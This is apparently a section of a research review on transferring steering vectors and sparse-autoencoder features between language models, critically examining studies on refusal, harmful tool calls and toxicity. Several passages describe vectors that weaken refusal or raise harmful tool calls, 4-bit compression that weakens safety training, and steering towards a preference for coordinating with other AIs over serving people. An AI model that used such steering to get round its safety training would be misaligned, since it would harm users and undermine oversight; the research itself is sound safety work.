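Matching features between separately trained SAEs is difficult even within one model. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that SAEs disagree on most features when only their random starting point differs. A failure to match features across two models may therefore result from SAE training rather than from differences in how the models represent concepts.

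Ognev and colleagues avoided matching by training a single dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families. Each model has its own matrices for translating activations into and out of the dictionary. The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in activations, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. The correlation between feature strengths in different models was 1.8 times as high as it was after matching separate SAEs. This gives some support to the assumption of equal strengths, but strengths can rise and fall together without being equal.

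For all twelve ordered pairs of models, the dictionary also reconstructed one model's activations from another's features more accurately than the best direct linear map did. The comparison favours the dictionary, because the receiving model's activations helped determine which features were active, so the result may not mean that the relation between families is nonlinear. The training also rewarded features that worked across models, so the result shows that researchers can build a good shared dictionary, but not that the models would learn the same features independently.

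*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) provides similar evidence. An SAE trained on a common space for Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models left 13% to 15% of the variance unexplained, and 10.6% for an OLMo model that was not among those four. These figures refer to variance within the common space, so they exclude anything lost in mapping the models into it.

Other researchers look for features that only one model has. Their main tool is the crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that learns one dictionary for two models and gives each feature a separate output vector in each model, d_A and d_B. The usual test for feature j is its relative size in model A:

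R_j = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 1 means the feature is found only in model A, a value near 0 means it is found only in model B, and a value near 0.5 means both models share it.

Counts of shared features depend heavily on how researchers train the crosscoder. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the standard method favours shared features because each one can reduce the error for both models at once. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) suggests that the method also overestimates sharing when the two models' activations differ a lot. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), however, warns that a common sparsity penalty can make shared features look specific to one model. A report that 80% of features are shared would therefore mean little without details of the training method.

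### From similar activations to the same behaviour

An alignment map can fit well overall and still miss the direction that an intervention needs. Researchers fit the map to reduce the average error over ordinary text, so the fit depends mostly on directions with a lot of variation. If refusal accounts for 1% of the variance in the receiver's activations, a map could get refusal completely wrong and still explain 95% of the variance. The map will also produce a vector for any input, including a concept that the receiver does not have.

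A correctly translated direction can still fail as a steering vector. Researchers fit the map to ordinary activations, but steering produces unusual ones, and two models can respond differently to the same change in activations. Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models functioned similarly even though their internal representations did not match. Similarity scores are therefore useful mainly for choosing which pairs of models to test.

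## Can a small model's steering vector steer a larger model of the same family?

Usually it can. In most published tests within a family, a vector from one model shifted another model's behaviour as intended. It is less clear that translating a vector works better than deriving a new one from the receiving model. In the most thorough of these studies, the new vector often did at least as well as the translated one, and so did some much cruder directions.

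### Copying a vector unchanged

The simplest method is to copy the vector unchanged. This requires both models to have the same width, so it cannot transfer a vector to a larger model, but it shows how much of the effect survives when only the training differs. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports copying vectors among the base, chat and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, and between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1. The researchers trained one vector for every layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems, rather than computing the vectors as differences of means.

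The table gives the share of the native gain that each copy kept.

| Receiver | Vectors from base | Vectors from chat | Vectors from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | native | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 0.94 | native | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 | native |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | native | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 0.55 | native | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B mathematics | 0.32 | 0.05 | native |
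| Llama 3.1 8B base | native | 0.28 | no such model |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 0.74 | native | no such model |

Only one of the 14 copied vectors did harm, and the median one kept about a third of the native gain. Vectors transferred better from a base model to its chat version (0.55 to 0.94) than from the chat version to the base model (0.28 to 0.38).

These shares can mislead when a model's own vectors raise its score only slightly. The worst result, −0.34, comes from the 7-billion-parameter chat model, whose own vectors raised its average score from 35.8% to 38.9%. The copied vectors lowered the unsteered score by one point, to 34.8%. The best result, 0.94, comes from the smaller chat model, which had a much larger gain. It scored 13.4% without steering, 23.2% with the base model's vectors and 23.8% with its own.

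The Llama results also depended on the chat template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. In the runs shown in the table, both Llama models used the same template. When the chat model used a different one, its own vectors still raised its score from 11.8% to 26.1%, but the base model's vectors left it at 11.7%. Vectors copied from the chat model to the base model also stopped working.

This may be because vectors trained this way partly affect the format of an answer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector trained only at the last layer mainly made answers begin with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. A copied safety vector therefore needs testing with the template the receiving model actually uses. These vectors were trained for mathematics, so the table is only indirect evidence about safety.

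### Translating through output embeddings

To reach a larger model, researchers need an alignment map, and to fit one they need matching pairs of vectors from the two models. The cheapest pairs are output embeddings. In its last step, a model scores each candidate token by multiplying its final, normalised activation c by a vector e for that token:

score = c·e

The vector e is the token's output embedding. Two models that share a tokenizer have embeddings for the same tokens, so researchers can pair the embeddings without running either model.

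Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, used such pairs to transfer a close relative of steering. They replace each embedding e with e + εWe, where W is a trained matrix and ε sets the strength. This adds ε·cᵀWe to the token's score. To move W to another model, they fit a matrix H that turns the receiver's embeddings e′ into the source's, and assume that H converts the final activations c′ as well:

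cᵀWe = (Hc′)ᵀW(He′) = c′ᵀ(HᵀWH)e′

The receiver therefore uses HᵀWH in place of W.

They trained the matrix W to make GPT-2 large less toxic, then moved it to models with 124 million to 6 billion parameters, and toxicity fell in all of them. For each prompt, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score, from 0 to 1. In the smallest GPT-2 model, these highest scores averaged 0.527 without steering, 0.307 with the transferred matrix and 0.296 with a matrix trained on that model. In GPT-2 medium, the transferred matrix did clearly worse than the model's own, with an average of 0.308 compared with 0.215.

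Lee and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary steering vectors. Using 100,000 tokens, they fitted a matrix A by least squares to map the source model's output embeddings to the receiver's. They then multiplied the source's steering vector v by A, scaled the result by α, and added it to the receiver's residual stream. They transferred vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and a preference for immediate rewards, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter version. On two-choice questions, the transferred vectors mostly changed the answers in the same way as the receiver's own vectors as α varied. On 1,199 prompts, toxicity vectors transferred between four sizes of GPT-2 also had mostly similar effects to the receiver's own.

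These comparisons rely on reading charts, since Lee and colleagues report no summary statistic for how closely the curves agree. They also varied the steering strength, using a coefficient of 20 for the three smaller GPT-2 models and 4 for the largest.

A map between output embeddings also works on vectors from the middle of a network. Lee and colleagues explain that adding a token's embedding to the residual stream, even at an early layer, can raise that token's score. The tokens closest to a translated vector often fit its trait. When they translated the vector for preferring immediate rewards from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 3-billion one, the closest tokens included "simpler" and "immediate".

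However, embeddings and activations do not always transform in the same way. Ignoring normalisation, suppose a receiver is identical to the source except that its activations are twice as long and its output embeddings half as long. Every score c·e stays the same, so the two models behave identically. A map fitted to the embeddings would halve a steering vector that should be doubled, making it four times too weak. A larger α would fix that, but if the scaling differed between coordinates, the vector's direction would also be wrong, which no α could fix.

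### Translating through activations

Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting the map to the activations themselves, choosing the matrix A and the offset p that make the errors in

h_R ≈ A h_S + p

as small as possible. The offset is needed because the average activation differs between the models.

Because v = μ₊ − μ₋, translating both averages and subtracting gives

(Aμ₊ + p) − (Aμ₋ + p) = A(μ₊ − μ₋) = Av.

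The offset p cancels, so the translated vector is Av. It also cancels in the weighted average that Bonás and colleagues use, because the weights sum to zero. They drop the offset, but Bello and colleagues add it and steer with Av + p.

A small example shows what the extra term can do. Suppose the source has two coordinates and the receiver three, and the map is

(x, y) → (2x, y, x + y) + (5, 0, −1).

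For v = (2, 0), the correct translation is Av = (4, 0, 2). Adding the offset p gives (9, 0, 1), which is about 20 degrees off. The correct vector for steering in the opposite direction is (−4, 0, −2), but translating −v with the offset gives (1, 0, −3), which is 82 degrees off and has almost none of the intended effect. The offset also adds the same component to every translated vector, whatever trait the vector represents. The error is small if p is short compared with Av, but Bello and colleagues do not report the length of either.

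Bonás and colleagues rescale the mapped vector Av to length one and choose a new steering strength, so they do not rely on the map to set it. If the map were exact, the same strength α would work in both models, because adding αv in the source would correspond to adding αAv in the receiver. Real maps are not exact, and least squares tends to shrink whatever it cannot predict well.

### From Gemma-2 2B to 9B

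Bello and colleagues trained their map on ten million tokens of general text. For the chat models, chat conversations made up a third of the mix. They recommend connecting layers at a similar relative depth, but the maps they list connect layer 20 in both models. Layer 20 is 77% of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers and 48% through the larger model's 42.

Their safety test used a vector that weakens refusal. They derived it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, steered at a range of strengths, and had GPT-4.1 rate each response as harmless or harmful. They conclude that the translated vector had the same effect as the native one, whether they translated it from the smaller model to the larger or the reverse.

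The curves suggest that the translated vector works, but the test is too small to show that it works as well as the native one. Each point on the curve averages 15 responses. If half of them are harmless, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the harmless rates for the two vectors could differ by about 33 points at the same steering strength without the test clearly showing it.

A second test used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on traits such as narcissism and openness. For each question, Bello and colleagues measured how strongly the steered 9-billion-parameter model preferred one answer over the other. Average correlations between the scores under the native vector and those under the translated one ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

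These correlations probably overstate the similarity. The unsteered model prefers some answers much more strongly than others, and both sets of steered scores reflect those preferences. Two vectors that did almost nothing would therefore produce almost perfectly correlated scores. Correlating the changes from the unsteered scores would be a better test, as would including a random vector for comparison.

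They also tried mapping feature strengths from an SAE trained on the smaller model to the larger model's activations. This steered better than mapping activations to activations, at least for writing in capitals, mentioning dogs and writing in French. This may be because the SAE had already separated the trait from everything else in the activation.

Whether steering vectors transfer between Gemma-2 models also depends on the behaviour. Chen and colleagues translated vectors between the same two sizes, but these had almost no effect on two language tasks.

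### PRISM's three model pairs

Bonás and colleagues ran a larger and better-controlled test, on harmful tool calls. They translated vectors from Qwen3.5-9B to 27B, from Ministral-3-8B to 14B, and from Llama-3.1-8B to 70B. They used separate scenarios for each step, with 35 to derive the vectors, 16 to choose the layer, 17 to choose the strength and 40 for the final test. They kept closely related requests in the same set.

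The final test had 800 responses per condition, from 40 scenarios in five languages with four samples of each. The scenarios form only 19 groups of related requests, so these responses provide less evidence than 800 independent ones would. The confidence intervals account for this by resampling whole groups.

They fitted each map on 1,024 harmless tool-use inputs, taking one activation per input from each model. Plain least squares would fail here. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so infinitely many matrices would fit 1,024 examples perfectly, and most would predict new ones badly. They therefore compressed the activations first. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activations vary most, and they kept the top 256 in each model. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, then linked the two compressed versions by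 minimising

‖Y − BX‖² + λ‖B‖².

X and Y hold the compressed activations of the source and the receiver, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The full map is

A = P_R B P_Sᵀ,

where P_Sᵀ compresses a source vector, B translates it, and P_R expands it to the receiver's width. Another 512 inputs served to choose the number of components and the penalty, and a further 512 to measure the error. All three pairs did best with 256 components, the most on offer, so a larger number might have worked better still.

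Compression discards any part of the steering vector that lies outside the retained directions. Measured by squared length, the maps kept 24% of the vector in Qwen, 59% in Ministral and 42% in Llama. Neither this share nor the prediction error tracked the effect on behaviour. Ministral had the most accurate map and the weakest effects, while Llama had the least accurate map and the largest reduction in harmful calls. These results are a reason not to judge a map by its fit to ordinary text, but three pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

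They calculated the spread of activations along the vector, their unit of steering strength, as

σ = 1.4826 × median |u − median(u)|

Here u is an activation's position along the vector. For a bell-shaped distribution, σ equals the standard deviation, but a few extreme values barely affect it. Bonás and colleagues tested strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 in each direction.

They rejected any strength that lowered accuracy on 86 legitimate tool tasks by more than five percentage points, or that raised the rate of malformed, truncated, unparsable or repetitive output by more than five points. From the rest, they chose the smallest strength whose benefit was within one standard error of the best. To reduce the judging needed at this stage, they counted every valid call that would change something, whether or not it was harmful.

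### What the translated vectors did

In Ministral-3-14B, the translated vector cut the rate of harmful calls from 18.6% to 10.9%, a paired reduction of 7.65 points (95% interval 1.9 to 12.6). In Llama-3.1-70B, it cut the rate from 48.4% to 13.0%, a paired reduction of 35.15 points (23.2 to 46.5). Accuracy on 914 other legitimate tool tasks fell by 0.8 points in Ministral and did not change in Llama.

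The experiment could not test whether steering reduces harmful calls in Qwen3.5-27B. The unsteered model made no eligible calls in the 340 responses used to choose the steering strength, so the procedure selected no strength. The evidence that this safety improvement transfers therefore comes from the other two model pairs. Steering in the opposite direction raised harmful calls in all three receivers, by 76.0 points in Qwen, 3.6 in Ministral and 27.5 in Llama.

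These figures count calls that a model proposed, not calls that software carried out. Bonás and colleagues also tested the source models in simulated environments where the calls run. The vector in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the share of tasks with a harmful action from 59.5% to 41.8%. In Ministral-3-8B, the reduction was 2 percentage points and could have been due to chance, although the same vector had clearly reduced proposed calls. Bonás and colleagues did not run this test on the larger models, so nobody knows whether the translated vectors reduce harmful actions in addition to proposed calls.

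### Is the translated direction special?

A vector can change behaviour without representing what its name suggests. To test for this, Bonás and colleagues steered the larger models along several other directions, at the same layer and strength as the translated vector. The table shows the change in the rate of harmful calls, in percentage points.

| Direction | Ministral-3-14B, reducing | Ministral-3-14B, increasing | Llama-3.1-70B, reducing | Llama-3.1-70B, increasing |
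|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated vector | −7.7 | +3.6 | −35.2 | +27.5 |
| Native vector | −10.5 | +7.4 | −29.9 | +45.8 |
| Any tool call | −10.3 | +8.0 | −28.4 | +41.4 |
| Shuffled labels | +6.8 | −0.1 | −17.6 | +46.5 |
| Probe | −3.1 | +1.0 | −14.8 | +5.8 |
| Three random directions | −0.5 to +1.6 | 0.0 to +0.1 | −1.0 to +0.8 | −0.5 to +0.3 |

The random directions had almost no effect, so the effects do not come from simply adding any vector of that size. The test used only three random directions, but the gap is large.

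At equal strength, the native vector had the larger effect in three of the four columns. In Llama, the translated vector reduced harmful calls by 5.1 points more than the native vector, with an adjusted interval of 0.1 to 12.4. In Ministral, the native vector reduced harmful calls more, but it also lowered accuracy on legitimate tasks by 3.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the translated vector.

The "any tool call" direction is a more serious challenge. Bonás and colleagues derived it from the receiver's responses to the same harmful requests, but recorded only whether the model made a call, not whether the call was harmful. This direction matched or beat the translated vector in three columns. In the source models, it was almost identical to the native vector (cosine similarity above 0.99). The vector may therefore represent a tendency to act on a harmful request instead of answering in words.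 It does not seem to suppress tool use in general, because accuracy on legitimate tool tasks did not fall much.

Shuffling the labels among groups of requests should destroy most of the link between an activation and the behaviour that followed. In Llama, however, the direction computed from the shuffled labels still raised harmful calls by 46.5 points, more than the translated vector and about as much as the native one. The shuffle was incomplete, because labels could be swapped only between groups of the same size. It was also a single draw, so the resulting direction may have pointed towards tool use by luck.

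The choice of layer could also have contributed. The Llama vectors act at the second-to-last layer, where little processing remains, so they can directly make the tokens that begin a tool call more likely. Many directions built from real activations might do this to some extent. This explanation is untested, but it would fit the weaker results for shuffled labels in Ministral, where the vectors act halfway through the network.

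The Qwen results are the best evidence that translation carried over something specific. The translated vector produced a 76-point increase, compared with 19 points for the "any tool call" direction and zero for the probe and the shuffled labels.

Since native vectors are so competitive, the main reason to translate a vector is the shortage of bad examples described earlier. Bonás and colleagues also tested a simpler remedy for this shortage. They compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, which can weaken its safety training, and used the compressed copy's behaviour to label the original model's activations. The copy made about twice as many harmful calls as the original in Qwen3.5-9B (56 against 28, out of about 700 responses) and Ministral-3-8B (188 against 98), but fewer in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors from these labels worked about as well as native ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, they cut harmful calls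 by 25.1 points, compared with 26.5 for native vectors. Bonás and colleagues did not try the method on the larger models.

### How much depends on the judge?

No person checked which calls were harmful. The main results use labels from one language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. For Llama-3.1-70B, two other models judged every response that contained a candidate call, and they disagreed with each other on 59% of the 952 cases.

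| Judge | Harmful without steering | Harmful with translated vector | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 15.0% | 38.6 | 72% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.4% | 13.0% | 35.2 | 73% |
| Grok 4.5 | 18.3% | 5.9% | 12.4 | 68% |

The three language models used as judges classify different numbers of calls as harmful, so the reduction in percentage points varies threefold between them. The relative reduction is roughly 70% under each judge, which makes it the safer figure to quote for this model. It could still be wrong if all three judges make the same mistakes.

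### Did the strength carry over?

The PRISM experiments also roughly test whether a steering strength, measured in standardised units, transfers along with the vector. The table compares the strength chosen for the native vector in each smaller model with the strength chosen for the translated vector in the larger model of the same family.

| Family | Increasing: smaller model | Increasing: larger model | Reducing: smaller model | Reducing: larger model |
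|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 8 | 8 | none | none |
| Ministral-3 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For increases, the chosen strength stayed the same from the smaller to the larger model in two families and doubled in the third. For reductions, it stayed the same in Llama and rose fourfold in Ministral. Strengths differed more between families, by up to eightfold for increases and sixteenfold for reductions among the smaller models. The source model's strength is therefore a sensible place to start a search within the same family, and a much better guess than a strength from another family.

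The apparent agreement within families comes partly from the method. Each tested strength was double the one before, so two models listed at 4 could have quite different best values. Qwen's best strength was 8, the highest tested, so the true optimum may be higher in either model. The units also do not match exactly, because Bonás and colleagues measured the spread on harmful requests in the smaller models and on harmless inputs in the larger ones.

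A strength that suits a model's native vector may be wrong for a translated vector in the same model. For increases, the procedure gave the translated vector twice the native vector's strength in Qwen3.5-27B but half of it in Llama-3.1-70B. For reductions in Ministral-3-14B, it chose a strength of 1 for the translated vector and 0.25 for the native one.

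## Can a steering vector cross from one model family to another?

A steering vector usually keeps part of its effect when transferred to another model family. In the best-controlled test between families, translated vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native vector's effect. Some better-known results look stronger, but at least one comes from a test that was almost certain to succeed.

### What changes between families

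Models from different families usually have different tokenizers, so researchers cannot pair all of their output embeddings. Researchers usually fit maps between activations only at the last token of each text, so steering acts on many tokens that were not used to fit the map. Chat templates also differ, so the same question gives each model a slightly different input.

Training data and safety training differ too, and two models can respond very differently even to their own vectors. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, steered the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards eleven concepts. For one of these, a preference for coordinating with other AI systems over serving people, adding the difference between the class averages raised the probability of the matching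 answer from 30% to 75% in Llama 2, but only from 9% to 11% in Qwen2. Qwen2's lower starting point does not explain the difference, because the log-odds rose by about 2 in Llama 2 and only 0.2 in Qwen2. A vector translated perfectly between these models would therefore still have unequal effects.

### A test that was almost certain to succeed

Huang and colleagues translated each vector with a least-squares map. In their main test, they fitted the map on the same contrast texts that define the concept. They report that translated vectors failed to move the receiver towards the concept in only 4 of 216 cases, and that they performed about as well as native ones.

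The result is much weaker evidence of shared concepts than it seems. Let S be a table of the source's activations, with one text per row, and let R be the matching table for the receiver. Least squares looks for a map T that comes as close as possible to

ST = R.

If there are fewer texts than source coordinates, and no row of S is a combination of the other rows, the fit is exact. A difference of means is a weighted sum of rows, v_S = cᵀS, where c gives a weight of 1/n₊ to each text with the trait and −1/n₋ to each text without it. Its translation is therefore

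v_S T = cᵀST = cᵀR = v_R,

which is the receiver's native vector. The receiver's own activations on the contrast texts went into the map, and the translation simply retrieves them. The same would happen if R contained random numbers.

Seven of the eleven concepts use a difference of means. Each has 290 to 1,000 contrast items, or at most 2,000 texts if every item is a pair. The source models have 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates, so each concept has fewer texts than coordinates. The rows are probably also independent, since the texts all differ.

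The published scores fit this explanation. Across the seven concepts and six ordered pairs of models, answer probabilities under the translated and native vectors differed by a median of 0.23 percentage points and a maximum of 2.1. Rounding errors could explain such small differences.

For the other four concepts (harmfulness, fairness, happiness and fear), the vector is the main direction of variation among the differences instead of their average. Under the same conditions, the translated vector is a weighted sum of the receiver's own differences, but it may not equal the native vector because the weights come from the source.

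This also weakens a result about model size. A harmfulness vector from Qwen2-0.5B made up to 88% of Qwen2-7B's responses harmful, but at most 54% of the smaller model's own. Huang and colleagues again fitted the map on the concept's own texts, so the larger model's data may have supplied much of the vector's strength.

### Maps fitted on other texts

A more informative test is to fit the map on texts about one concept and use it to translate the vector for another. When Huang and colleagues did this, the number of failures they reported rose from 4 to 17 out of 216.

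The total of 216 appears to include unsteered and native scores. Only 108 of the published scores are for translated vectors. Of these, 10 fell short of the unsteered score with maps made from the concept's own texts, and 22 did with maps made from another concept's texts. In all 10 cases with the concept's own texts, the native vector also fell short, as one would expect if the translated and native vectors were nearly identical. In 15 of the 22 cases with another concept's texts, the native vector worked. Many of the shortfalls are small, and each score comes from only about 50 questions or responses.

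The average scores over the six ordered pairs show how much of the effect remained.

| Measure | Unsteered | Map from the concept's own texts | Map from another concept's texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the matching answer, seven concepts | 56.9% | 68.5% | 66.9% |
| Trait score in open answers, seven concepts (0–10) | 3.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Happiness score (0–10) | 5.0 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear score (0–10) | 4.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
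| Gendered words in a medical text (lower is fairer) | 78% | 51% | 42% |
| Harmful outputs | 1% | 94% | 51% |

On two-choice questions, the transferred vectors kept most of their effect (10.0 of 11.6 points). In open answers to prompts about the same seven concepts, they kept about half of it. The fear vector lost nearly all of its effect, and only the fairness vector's effect grew.

These comparisons also vary the steering strength along with the map. For the last four measures in the table, Huang and colleagues chose the coefficient by hand for each pair of models. In Qwen2, the fear vector's coefficient was 6 with the concept's own map but 0.5 with the other map. A translated vector's length depends on the map, so the two coefficients are not comparable, and part of the lost effect may be due to steering too weakly.

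Sadeghi and Becker avoided both problems. They fitted their maps on 12,800 Wikipedia passages without concept labels, and compared translated and native vectors at strengths that disturbed predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The table shows the share of the native vector's effect that the translated vector kept in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

| Source → receiver | Truthfulness | Sentiment |
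|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 64% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 44% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 54% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 62% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 69% | 81% |

A third vector made the models say "I don't know" more often when they were likely to be wrong. Translated versions kept 30% to 79% of its effect.

Part of the loss may come from the maps rather than the models. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in activations on new neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. The choice of source direction also mattered. A direction between the difference of means and the best probe transferred better in all six pairs for sentiment, with 79% to 120% of the effect of the receiver's own difference of means, but in only two pairs for truthfulness.

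These are the most trustworthy figures for transfer between families, but they cover three models and three concepts. The truthfulness and sentiment results are also changes in the probabilities of answers or words, which may not alter what the model writes.

### Describing a direction by its similarity to 300 prompts

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* does without a fitted map. It describes each direction by its similarity to a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and works as follows:

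1. Run the same 300 prompts through every model and record the last-token activation at one layer. Subtract the model's average and scale each result to length one. This gives every model its own anchor vectors a₁ to a₃₀₀.
2. In each source model, compute a difference of means v from 100 pairs of examples. Record its cosine similarity to each anchor, aᵢ·v/‖v‖. The resulting list has 300 numbers whatever the model's width.
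3. Average the lists from all the source models into one list, c.
4. In the receiver, add up the anchor vectors with these weights: v_R = c₁a₁ + … + c₃₀₀a₃₀₀.

The study covered ten behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and toxicity, in one model each from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma families. Lists for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 between pairs of the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, and 0.19 between the Gemma model and the other four.

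Refusal was among the most consistent behaviours, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.94 outside Gemma. This is encouraging for safety work, but the refusal vector comes from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones. The models may therefore distinguish harmful requests in similar ways and still respond to them differently.

A cosine of 0.79 is also hard to interpret without knowing the cosines that unrelated directions produce. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, for the least favourable pair and concept, 5% of directions computed from shuffled labels had a cosine above 0.66 with the receiver's native vector.

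For detection, the researchers trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of four models and tested them on the fifth. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random example with the trait scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC averaged 0.95 for the four similar families and 0.74 for Gemma. When the classifier had to choose among all ten behaviours, where guessing would give 10%, accuracy was 83% for the four families and 16% for Gemma.

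Some of this success probably comes from distinguishing the datasets rather than the behaviours. For toxicity, the positive examples were toxic comments and the negative ones were news articles, which differ in much more than toxicity. On models other than Gemma, AUROC averaged 0.985 for the four behaviours whose positive and negative examples came from different datasets. It averaged 0.92 for the other six, and was only 0.77 for anger versus joy.

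### How much did refusal change?

The refusal experiments steer Mistral-7B with a vector from another model. The study reports shifts in refusal of 0.22, 0.43 and 0.46 on three sets of requests, but these are differences between steering at strength −5 and at strength +5. The change from the unsteered model is smaller.

| Test set | Translated, −5 | Unsteered | Translated, +5 | Native, +5 | Random, +5 |
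|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 64% | 81% | 86% | 89% | 82% |
| JailbreakBench | 22% | 33% | 65% | 54% | 47% |
| XSTest | 54% | 86% | 100% | 94% | 88% |

The translated vector raised the refusal rate by 5, 32 and 14 percentage points compared with the unsteered model. The 32-point increase was on JailbreakBench, where a random vector of the same length raised the rate by 14 points. The refusal rate here is the share of responses that a safety classifier labelled safe, so a harmless but garbled response counts as a refusal.

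Steering at this strength may garble the output. A random vector at +5 or −5 cut Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 64% to about 15%. The study does not report mathematics accuracy under the refusal vector, so it is unclear whether +5 is within that vector's safe range. The translated vector beat the native one on two of the three test sets, which suggests that averaging over several source models can compensate for not using the receiver's own examples.

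### Did the choice of layer create the agreement?

The researchers chose each model's layer from seven depths to maximise agreement between families. They reported the agreement at those same layers, so the figure of 0.79 is partly a result of the search. The search also compared native directions, which require labelled examples from every model, including the one later treated as unseen. The claim that a new model needs no labelled examples therefore applies to the vector but not to the choice of layer.

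This makes little difference for detection. When the researchers used the same relative depth in all five models, anywhere from half to seven eighths of the way through, average AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.91, compared with 0.90 for the chosen layers. They did not repeat the steering experiment with matched depths. It would be fairer to choose the layers using some behaviours and measure agreement on others, or to use a fixed depth for the unseen model.

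### Why the anchor method loses the dose

The anchor method cannot transfer steering strength. Its second step divides the vector v by its length, so the list of cosines does not preserve that length.

The last step then changes the vector again. Suppose the source and the receiver are the same model and v has length one. A faithful method would return v, but this one returns

v_R = Mv, with M = a₁a₁ᵀ + … + a₃₀₀a₃₀₀ᵀ.

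The matrix M stretches v most in the directions in which the anchors vary most. If it stretches one direction 100-fold and another fourfold, the vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (60, 3.2), which is 60 times as long and turned by about 50 degrees. Doubling the number of similar anchors would roughly double the new vector's length. Replacing the last step with a pseudoinverse would undo the stretching in this example, except for any part of v that the anchors do not cover.

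The study rescales directions to length one and applies them at the same strengths in every receiving model. Given the residual stream norms reported earlier for Llama-3.1-8B (9.4) and Gemma-2-9B (403.3), a steering vector applied at strength 5 would have more than half the norm of the residual stream in Llama but only about 1% of it in Gemma. A weak effect in Gemma could therefore result from too little strength, even if the direction were right.

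### Is Gemma really different?

Gemma's low agreement may mean that it represents behaviours differently or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for its activations. Sadeghi and Becker's results point to the second explanation, at least for Gemma 3. Sentiment vectors translated into Gemma-3-12B from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's native vector, yet they kept 72% and 70% of that vector's effect.

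The native vector was the odd one, since it was barely better than guessing as a classifier (AUROC 0.63). Most of its length probably lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment. Correcting the vectors for how much activations vary in each direction raised the cosines to as much as 0.50 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen. Nobody has tried this correction in the anchor study, which used Gemma 2. Classifiers trained only on Gemma's anchor coordinates in that study still reached an average AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, so the two models' representations evidently have much in common.

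Scaling pushes to the same fraction of the residual stream's norm can also fail between families. At the layer Sadeghi and Becker steered, the norm was about 40,000 in Gemma, 40 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. A push of 10% of the norm disturbed Gemma's predictions about 100 times as much as the other models', so they used 1% for Gemma. For small pushes, the disturbance grows with the square of the push, so matching by norm would have made Gemma's push roughly ten times too large.

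Vision-language models can look just as incompatible. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), emotion vectors from Ministral-3 had cosines near zero with those of two other models. Maps fitted on neutral faces raised the cosines to 0.64–0.72 and restored steering in both directions. Maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs raised them only to 0.39–0.49, but steering still worked. A low cosine is therefore a reason to try a better map before concluding that two models do not share a concept.

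### What kind of map, and from which texts?

A rotation is the simplest candidate for an alignment map. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found that copying a vector between separately trained runs of the small Pythia-70m model could reverse its effect, and recommends fitting a rotation first. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) fits a rotation on some concepts and tests it on others that share no word stems with them, which avoids the problem in Huang and colleagues' main test. The paper also adjusts the steering strength to each receiving model's own scale.

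Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Thinking in Different Spaces*, found that across 20 pairs of models, 17 of them from different families, a rotation predicted one model's activations worse than a constant would (average R² of −0.56), while a general linear map reached 0.34. But a pure rotation cannot correct for differences between the models' average activations, and these averages cancel out of a steering vector anyway. When Sadeghi and Becker fitted rotations after subtracting the averages, probes transferred about as well as with the usual maps in 10 of 12 cases, though they did not use the rotations for steering.

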